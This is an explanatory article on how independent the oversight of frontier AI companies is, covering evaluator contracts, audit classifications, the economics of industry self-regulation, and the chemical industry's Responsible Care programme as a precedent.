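# Self-governance and independent oversight of AI companies

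## What makes oversight independent of the company it watches

Oversight of AI companies means checking how they build, test and release their systems, and getting them to act on the findings. Inside the companies, staff test models before release and boards review the results. Outside testers, auditors, journalists, academics and government agencies also provide oversight. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and its value depends on what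 the companies mean by "independent".

### One test under two contracts

Suppose a developer wants an outside opinion on whether its new model could help an amateur break into a company's computer network. The developer could write a contract that lets it pick the testing team, list the tasks the team may run and approve the report before anyone else reads it. Alternatively, a public body could choose and pay the team, and the team could decide what to try and publish its conclusions after giving the developer a chance to correct mistakes. Under either arrangement, the team reports that the model gave an amateur no useful help.

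How much a reader can infer from that clean result depends on how often a dangerous model would also get one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is dangerous, and that a safe model always gets a clean report. If a team under the outside contract catches four dangerous models in five, a clean report lowers the suspicion to about 5%. Now suppose the developer leaves the harder tasks off its list, so the team catches only two dangerous models in five, and the developer's reviewers soften half of what it catches until the findings read as harmless. Four dangerous models in five then get a clean report, which lowers the reader's suspicion only to about 17%, even though the testers may have worked carefully on every task they were given.

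Some real agreements resemble the developer's contract in part. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements and must submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". Anything a tester creates or discovers by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, as do the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it never makes payment depend on the results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, disclosed in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Readers can infer less from a report that needed the company's approval, even if the company never changes a finding,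 because they cannot see the reports it would have refused.

### Evaluations, audits and regulation

An AI evaluation is most commonly a set of questions or scenarios that researchers give a model to analyse its responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. It uses "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, measuring how well a model writes malicious code is an evaluation, while checking that the company ran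 the tests it had promised, on the version it released and with the safeguards it described, is closer to an audit. "Evaluator" usually means a person or organisation that tests models or examines a developer's safety practices.

A regulator can make rules binding and penalise a company for breaking them, while an auditor without legal backing can only report its findings. Regulators and auditors often work together. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want private auditors to do most of the examining, and governments to set minimum requirements for the auditors and punish negligent audits.

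Usage in AI is looser than these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not explicitly specify an auditor role. Most of the people doing the work were neither external nor independent, and the review concluded that the supposed audits looked more like evaluations.

Auditors traditionally classify audits by who conducts them, as *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, such as a customer, examines them or hires someone to do so, usually to check the company's compliance with the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party takes on the specific job of auditing, typically against standards fixed in advance. Raji and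 colleagues also distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the auditee (the company under audit), from external oversight, by people with no such tie. The two classifications don't always match, because a consultant hired by the auditee may call the work a third-party audit even though the contract makes it internal oversight.

These categories can hide how much control a company has over its own oversight. "Domesticated oversight" is a descriptive label, with no settled technical definition, for any oversight in which the company under scrutiny controls the standard, the staff, the pay, the access, the publication or the continuation of the arrangement. Self-governance, in which a single company sets and enforces rules on itself, is domesticated by design. Industry self-regulation, in which companies in one industry jointly set and enforce rules on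 one another, reduces each company's control but keeps control within the industry. A government agency can also become domesticated through regulatory capture, when it comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. An independent audit is an examination against a stated standard by a party whose appointment, income and conclusions the auditee does not control. The label is not an accusation, since people inside a domesticated arrangement may be honest and very good at their jobs.

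### Six questions

Six questions locate the control in any particular arrangement:

1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who chooses and pays the overseer?
3. Who sets the scope and the access?
4. Who decides what to publish?
5. What follows a bad finding?
6. Who can end the arrangement?

In almost every real arrangement, the answer to each of these questions is mixed. A developer may write its own standard in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A legislature may write the standard instead, or a company may draft one for a regulator to approve.

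Professional codes treat an auditor's independence in appointment and pay as all or nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a scale from 0 to 3 in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. Self-review scores 0, and a second team in the same organisation and reporting line scores 1. A separate firm that the auditee engages and pays scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if a party other than the auditee appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access.

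Scope and access come in degrees as well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) described the terms on which OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will work within the company for four months. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo will see far more than an ordinary user does, but OpenAI still decides the limits of that access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs: computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had only design authority never got beyond partial independence.

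Publication is harder to settle, because some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes a sensible compromise. Under it, a company may correct errors and point out dangerous details, and an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, but the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for any cuts should stay on the record.

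A bad finding may lead to nothing, a recommendation, a delayed release or a legal penalty. Where no law applies, the developer decides what happens. The power to end the arrangement can also influence findings, because an evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, even if nobody asks. Adan and colleagues therefore count a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for as long as it runs, but computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

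Independence depends on an evaluator's tools as well as its financial and employment ties. Evaluators increasingly use AI to do the checking, and an auditor who relies on the auditee's own model may overlook the problems that model fails to detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to account for shared errors. If *n* reviewers make mistakes with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of reviewers is equivalent to at most two independent ones. They cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, though those judges were scoring text and an audit may differ.

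Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit by its weakest part. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a 0 if it runs the auditee's model on logs that the auditee reports itself. This rule is a good warning against letting one strength hide other weaknesses, but it is too strict as a general description of oversight, because a safeguard in one place can partly make up for a weakness in another. For example, an auditor that depends on the auditee for fees still has a reason to resist the auditee's wishes if it could lose its accreditation for careless work.

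### Third-party audits in name only

Raji and colleagues take the point about labels furthest. People want an outside auditor because an outsider can examine what the company would rather not and report the findings. But a company that selects and pays its auditor can choose someone agreeable. If it also controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, it can exclude awkward questions and withhold the records that would answer them. If little has to happen after the audit, even a damning result has little effect on the company. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit with all these features may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company carries out on itself.

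Their examples come from companies that sell hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled the audit's scope. The auditors reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's job-candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. At Pymetrics, the auditors called their method a "cooperative audit" and let the company help frame the questions.

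To see how other fields handle the problem, Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit systems, nearly all of them American and federal. They sorted each by how it selects its targets and scope, how independent its auditors are, what access and protection the auditors get, what professional standards bind them, and what happens afterwards. Ten of the thirteen count as third-party audits, and these differ widely among themselves, as a selection shows:

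| Subject of the audit | Who selects and pays | Auditor | Must auditors rotate? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Auditee | Private | No | Laboratory tests |
| Medical devices (single audit programme) | Auditee | Private | No | Site visits, documents |
| Financial statements | Auditee | Private | Yes | Site visits, accounts, governance records |
| Greenhouse gas reports (California) | Auditee | Private | Yes | Site visits, emissions data, interviews |
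| Clinical trials | Regulator | Public | No | Site visits, patient records |
| Nursing homes | Regulator | Public | No | Site visits, clinical records, interviews |

In six of the ten third-party systems surveyed, the audited party chooses and pays its auditor, despite evidence from several industries that this makes auditors more lenient. In all six, however, an official body must accredit or recognise the auditor, and all the systems surveyed give auditors some access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues considered the lack of such access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Their survey shows that readers can learn very little from the label "third-party" alone. It cannot show which safeguard is effective, because they call their evidence selective and count government inspections as audits.

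### What insiders know

Insiders are still needed. A developer's own staff know how they trained the model and which results surprised them. They can notice a problem halfway through training, months before an outsider has a contract, and fix it that week. Most outsiders also lack the equipment to run some tests. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if a malicious user retrained it. This took large-scale experiments on equipment that few organisations outside the major laboratories have, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. Having outsiders rerun the experiments would have been more independent, but on weaker equipment they might have learned less.

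Keeping the same auditor for a long time involves the same trade-off, because the auditor learns the company's systems but also gets used to its people. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that monitors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before.

Inside a company, the people who would suffer from an unfavorable finding often decide what happens to it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can ship on time, and they consider internal audit alone too weak to convince outsiders. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes further and calls governance by the governed party a contradiction in terms, which means that a company overseeing itself is not being governed at all.

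The comparison holds for anything that works like a licence or a verdict, because a company's certification of itself should not settle a stranger's doubts. But much of a safety team's work is different. Finding and fixing a flaw makes a model safer no matter who signs the report, and Raji and colleagues likewise object only to relying on internal audits alone. Sawaf grants that only the developer can currently see deep inside a model, but argues that outsiders should do the judging without losing that access. Financial auditors and bank supervisors already work this way, as outsiders who read internal records.

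### Independence without competence

An overseer can be independent of a company and still fail to check for important problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this in 2019, after outside researchers had published an audit called Gender Shades. The agency then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly note that a badly designed audit can earn a high grade on their own scale and be worth almost nothing.

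A developer's safety team usually has the skill to oversee the company but not the independence, and too few people in AI have both. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they examine. They would let recent employees of AI companies work under the lead auditors on narrow technical tasks, provided they disclose their interests.

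## When companies have reason to police themselves

A developer's staff may be best placed to find a danger in its model, but the company still needs a reason to act on it. Acting takes time and money that competitors may not spend. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades in industries that pollute, sell investments or share a natural resource. They find that companies restrain themselves when doing so protects something they would otherwise lose, and when each expects its rivals to follow the same rule.

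### What restraint protects

Companies often police themselves to avoid a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons why a company might voluntarily cut its pollution: doing so may discourage environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, reduce future liability, prevent boycotts and bring fewer inspections. A company that can meet a strict standard cheaply may instead cut pollution to encourage the government to impose that standard on everyone, which raises its rivals' costs.

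Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats this reputation as a commons, a resource that every member uses and any member can damage. It cites research which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Outsiders often cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, so they penalise them all. The US government, for example, could not establish which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged every producer a fee for the clean-up. Chemical companies later set up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, hoping to improve the industry's reputation (Lenox, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*,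 2004).

Customers can punish a company by leaving, but this mostly protects the customers themselves. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that hurt a product's buyers than accidents that hurt bystanders. An industry's own policing can also weaken the pressure from customers. In the model in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), customers can control a seller through its reputation or through investigations, which are costly but penalise only sellers who cheated. Sellers may gain by setting up a body to run the investigations, because investigations replace reputational penalties, and customers can end up worse off.

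Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it would have to pay for. Insurance weakens that reason because the insurer pays instead, but insurers can preserve it by charging risky clients more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collects cases in which insurers made their clients safer and others in which they underpriced the risk to win business.

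### Ten firms and one law

A company bears the whole cost of its restraint but shares much of the benefit with its rivals, which tempts it to show less restraint. The following example uses invented numbers to show how strong that temptation can be.

Ten firms can each adopt a safety measure that costs 10. If none does, there is a 60% chance that the legislature passes a law costing each firm 40. If all ten do, the chance falls to 20%. The 40-point drop cuts each firm's expected cost from the law by 16 (40% of 40), so each gains 6 after paying for the measure.

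Each firm, however, makes only its own decision. If every firm contributes equally to the drop, one firm's compliance moves the chance by 4 points, which is worth 1.6 to that firm. The table shows a firm's total expected cost, counting both the measure and the risk of the law:

| | The other nine comply | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm complies | 18 | 32.4 |
| This firm does not | 9.6 | 24 |

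The ten firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves 8.4 by not complying, whatever the others do, so none of them complies. Each then faces a cost of 24, though it would have faced only 18 if all had complied.

A penalty can change a firm's choice by cancelling the 8.4 it saves by not complying. If the industry detects half of all violations, the expected penalty is half the stated one, so the stated penalty must be at least 16.8. In general, the stated penalty must be at least (*c* − *b*/*n*)/*d*, where *c* is the cost of the measure, *b* is the benefit to each firm if all comply, *n* is the number of firms and *d* is the chance of detection.

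| Case | Benefit to each firm if all comply | Benefit to a firm from its own compliance | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, 50% detection | 16 | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| Two firms | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| A hundred firms | 16 | 0.16 | 19.7 |
| Ten firms, 10% detection | 16 | 1.6 | 84 |
| Ten firms, chance of a law falls only from 30% to 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 18.4 |

Self-policing works much better when there are very few firms, but it makes little difference whether there are ten or a hundred. Poor detection of violations is a bigger problem. If only 10% of violations are detected, the penalty needed to deter them is more than twice the cost of the law the firms are trying to avoid, and a member of a voluntary association would resign rather than pay it.

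With the weaker threat in the last row, the measure costs 10 and brings each firm only 8, so the firms would not want it even if they could bind one another. Restraint has to lower the chance of the law by at least 25 percentage points to be worth its cost. Firms therefore have no reason for restraint if the legislature is certain to act anyway. If the chance is 95% without the measure and 90% with it, the reduction is too small to justify the expense.

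The example assumes that each firm's conduct counts equally, but in some industries a single scandal could bring on the law. If one violation raises the chance of the law from 20% back to 60%, a firm that trusts the other nine to comply will comply too, because defecting would save it 10 and cost it 16. But a firm that expects even one of the others to cheat gains nothing by complying. Self-policing in such an industry can therefore last as long as the firms trust one another, but it can collapse quickly if they stop.

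### Doing just enough

The example so far counts only the effects on the firms. Suppose the measure also prevents 150 of harm to the public, and a stronger one, costing each firm 30, would prevent 600. The stronger measure is much better for society, since it prevents 450 more harm for an extra 200 in costs across the industry. The firms will still choose the weaker one if it satisfies the legislature, because even acting together, they would not pay 30 each to avoid a risk worth 16 to each of them.

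Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how firms can head off a law by regulating themselves. They assume that consumers can get a law only by organising politically, which takes money and effort. Firms can therefore keep consumers out of politics by giving them part of what they want, which leaves them with less to gain from a campaign. This makes consumers better off, whereas in ordinary models of market competition an established company deters a new rival by making entry less profitable.

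If a law would be worth 100 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30, for instance, firms can prevent the campaign by offering voluntary measures worth slightly more than 70, the net gain consumers could expect from a successful campaign. If campaigning would cost 80, firms need offer only slightly more than 20. The amount of self-regulation therefore depends on how easily the public can organise as well as on how much harm the industry does.

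Maxwell and colleagues also tested the prediction on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases when membership rose. The result supports the model, although higher membership may also reflect customers or neighbours who care more about pollution.

A second model, from *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005), covers enforcement by a self-regulatory organisation. This is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. The members in the model are brokers who invest customers' money. A broker can falsely report that an investment did badly and keep the difference, and the customer cannot check. The organisation decides how often to investigate and how to penalise fraud, and DeMarzo and colleagues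 assume that it wants to maximise its members' welfare.

When investigations are rare, customers have to keep brokers honest by paying them a larger share of any gains. Lax enforcement therefore raises the income of every broker, including the honest ones, even though brokers compete for customers. The organisation investigates less often than customers would choose. If the government can also investigate, the organisation investigates more, but only just enough to keep the government from stepping in.

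*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) tested in a laboratory the theory that the threat of government oversight leads a self-regulator to investigate more. Participants played the self-regulator and the government, and in the main version each could investigate none, 32% or 67% of the reports of bad results. The self-regulator would earn the most, 17 points, if it investigated 32% and the government investigated none. But the government would then do better by adding its own investigations, which would cut the self-regulator's earnings to 10. If the self-regulator investigated 67%, the government had no reason to step in and the self-regulator earned 11. The participants' choices supported the theory.

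The result depends on two assumptions: that government investigations cost more than the industry's own, and that the government sees how strict the self-regulator is before choosing its response. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, changed the second assumption, because in many industries a self-regulator can announce strict enforcement and then do less, and the government finds out only afterwards. Van Koten predicted that the self-regulator would then do no investigating and leave it all to the government, whose investigations cost more. With the payoffs from the earlier experiment, the self-regulator's earnings fall from 11 to 8 and the government's from 13 to 6. Van Koten's own experiments supported this prediction too. The remedy may be fairly light, since the government only needs to check that the self-regulator does what it announced and punish it if it does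 not.

### Five conditions

The example and the models together suggest that self-policing works best under five conditions:

1. The industry has few firms, so each one's conduct noticeably affects what happens to all of them.
2. Other firms and the government can see what each firm actually does.
3. Violators face a penalty large enough to outweigh the saving, even after allowing for the chance of escaping detection.
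4. The public can credibly threaten something worse, and will hold back if the industry behaves well.
5. A firm's own losses from an accident rise with the harm to the public.

Without the first three, firms cheat one another. Without the last two, they can cooperate perfectly and still protect the public badly.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a partly similar list by studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had long managed. The successful groups had clear boundaries, rules that users helped make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated violations. In her laboratory experiments, groups that could talk face to face and chose their own system of fines reached about 90% of the best possible return. This is good evidence that people can sometimes overcome the temptation in the ten-firm example without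 a government forcing them to.

Ostrom's fishers, however, suffer directly when they overfish, while companies that share a reputation lose only when the public notices the damage and blames them. The companies may also lack the power to punish one another. Barnett and King point out that antitrust laws often forbid an industry body to control or penalise its members. In the ten-firm example, an association might calculate that it needs a penalty of 16.8 but be unable to impose any penalty at all.

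Government can supply the missing penalties. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends that a regulator start with persuasion and get tougher only when a company resists. Its "enforcement pyramid" runs from persuasion through warning letters, fines and criminal prosecution to suspending and finally revoking a licence. Most cases should end at the bottom because companies know that the upper levels exist. A regulator that can only revoke licences has less power than it seems to, because companies know that revocation is usually too drastic to use. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is too drastic for all but the most extraordinary offences.

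A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It begins with self-regulation, followed by "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules but the government approves them and enforces them if the companies fail to. The next level is ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and at the top punishment is mandatory. The threat of stricter regulation gives a trade association a reason to discipline members who free-ride. Ostrom asked governments to respect users' right to make their own rules, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite expect an industry to exploit that right unless the government is visibly ready to take it away.

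The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Braithwaite acknowledged in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. Such an agency may have frightened companies into complying, or it may be timid.

### How frontier AI compares

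Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it meets the first condition better than most industries. But the small number helps less when the companies are racing. The ten-firm example fixed the cost of restraint at 10. For an AI developer, the main cost of a safety measure may be a delay that lets a rival take the lead, and that cost grows with the value of leading. If it rose to 30, agreeing to restraint in order to avoid the law would not be worthwhile, however few companies had to sign.

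Trout gives evidence that AI companies value leading the AI race highly. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, and heads of several laboratories have described the outcome of the race as decisive for humanity. Trout notes that a race can in principle raise or lower spending on safety, depending on how much companies gain from safety research compared with other research. But safety research has large upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to competitors, so Trout expects companies to neglect safety research on rare catastrophes.

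Two recent papers find the same temptation in the AI supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a company that builds a general model and one that adapts it for a particular use. In at least one version, both companies do only the legal minimum on safety, but the minimums still leave both better off and the product safer because each can rely on the other's effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that a model's provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, in which case the other firms would collectively be willing to pay it to do more. In this analysis, a minimum standard for products built on the model does not reduce the provider's investment, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market.

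These results show that AI companies could sometimes want regulation for selfish reasons, but not how to enforce it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and sufficiently large fines, but enforcement is the hard part of regulating AI.

Rivals and officials can see a released model but not most of what happened before the release, such as which tests the company skipped or what its staff advised. A company can promise strict testing and then relax it under pressure, the situation in which van Koten's self-regulator stops investigating. Technical evidence, such as a cryptographic record of which model ran on which computers, might help, but it needs a trusted third party to give it meaning, as *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, points out. *Beyond Training* compares twenty mechanisms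 under four political scenarios and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of the four. Three mechanisms are blocked only under self-regulation, which has an advantage in just one, keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor. The ratings are judgements and assume that the industry has no certifier; companies that jointly set up accredited laboratories could do better.

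The threat of legislation is harder to assess because it changes with politics. A voluntary agreement between a government and an industry may mean that the companies are trying to avoid a law they expect, or that no law is coming. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) shows that governments may turn to such agreements, which offer companies modest help and good publicity, when political opposition rules out anything stronger. The document that six technology companies signed in September 2026 could fit either description.

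Braithwaite argues that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI. But persuasion works best when a regulator can credibly threaten a range of penalties. Closing a frontier developer that millions of businesses depend on would be about as hard as taking a television station off the air, so the intermediate penalties matter most.

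Of these conditions, AI is most likely to fail the last. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cause $1 trillion in damage. Removing the risk is worth $10 billion to the public but at most $1 billion to the company's owners, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full.

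Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability bill, roughly the most that any company can insure against commercially. In 2025, giants such as Google and Microsoft could, but many start-ups quite possibly could not. Some of Trout's figures are now badly out of date. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, for example, and the stock market now values it at over $1 trillion. The leading developers could probably survive a $20 billion bill, but a large enough catastrophe would still exceed what any of them could pay.

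Trout considers the race between companies and their shared reputation more serious problems than a shortage of assets, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This seems right for moderate accidents, since founders care about more than their companies' current assets. It is less reassuring about the largest accidents, where a founder's confidence that nothing will go wrong may matter more than how much the company would have to pay.

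Insurers currently do little to close the gap. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and more insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then have money at stake in the others' safety and a reason to inspect them. But the developers would own the insurer that inspects them, and the public would still bear any loss beyond the limit of the cover.

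## Self-policing in the chemical and nuclear industries

The American chemical and nuclear industries each began policing themselves after a disaster that discredited every company in the industry. Chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a joint safety programme, after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Responsible Care members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. Nuclear plants became much safer, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

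### What chemical companies promised

Gas that escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed trade associations' environmental codes, observed that associations impose them only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

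The Canadian industry launched Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices across the codes. The codes specified which procedures and specialists companies should have, but they did not set pollution or safety levels for companies to meet. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

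Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association relied mainly on meetings where leading companies could advise slow ones or embarrass them, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could in principle expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Its directors were executives of the member companies, and antitrust law limited the penalties they could impose on competitors. The association was also poorly prepared to act as a regulator because it had begun, in 1872, as a way for a few acid producers to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

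### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox considered whether such a programme might improve its members through shared expertise and embarrassment, even without penalties. Alternatively, they thought heavy polluters might join to hide among cleaner companies, and then relax because membership protected them from criticism. After an accident, for example, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had taken care.

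King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release. They scored each plant by how far its releases departed from that amount, then averaged the scores of each company's plants.

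Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join, as one would expect of the companies with the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to join, although members may simply have reported their releases more carefully.

Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That stricter test had little data, because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left after 1990, and few did.

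Another of King and Lenox's comparisons held up under the stricter test. From 1990 onwards, non-members' toxic releases fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had in the late 1980s, while members' releases fell only about 2 points faster. They suggest the programme may have led campaigners to focus on companies outside it. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted releases over the decade, so members could truthfully report great progress even if the programme contributed nothing. Lenox attributed the decline to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

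These comparisons could still mislead if the companies that joined differed from the rest in ways the data do not show. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used the fact that a company joins as a whole but each plant has its own releases. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, including its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect what the Louisiana plant releases, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

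Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to almost four years of the average decline. Their method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not help it cut pollution at another. This assumption is doubtful, but if it is wrong, the results probably make the programme look better than it was. The size of the increase is less certain than the absence of any benefit, because an earlier draft of the paper, which covered fewer plants, found an increase in only some of its tests.

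### A better result on accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

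The researchers think the programme worked better on accidents than on pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits and lower insurance costs. Senior managers can often prevent accidents just by paying more attention, and workers have an obvious interest in following their instructions. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive equipment, and some of the chemicals in the federal database were unregulated, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

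The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is fragile. The table shows the accident rates behind it.

| | Accidents a year per 100 plants |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The programme appears effective only because the statistical model implies that members would otherwise have had almost four times the non-members' rate. Some difference is likely, since members tended to be larger companies in dirtier branches of the industry, but a fourfold difference is large to accept without more evidence. The result is also significant only at the 10% level. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible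 Care may well have reduced accidents, but probably by much less than the estimated 69%.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors. The programme had been losing its purpose as government rules came to cover more of its original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Criticism from King and Lenox's research probably mattered too. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits their research with a direct role in the reform.

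From 2005, accredited auditing firms examined members' headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking its progress, but they do not require it to meet any particular level of emissions.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, although serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

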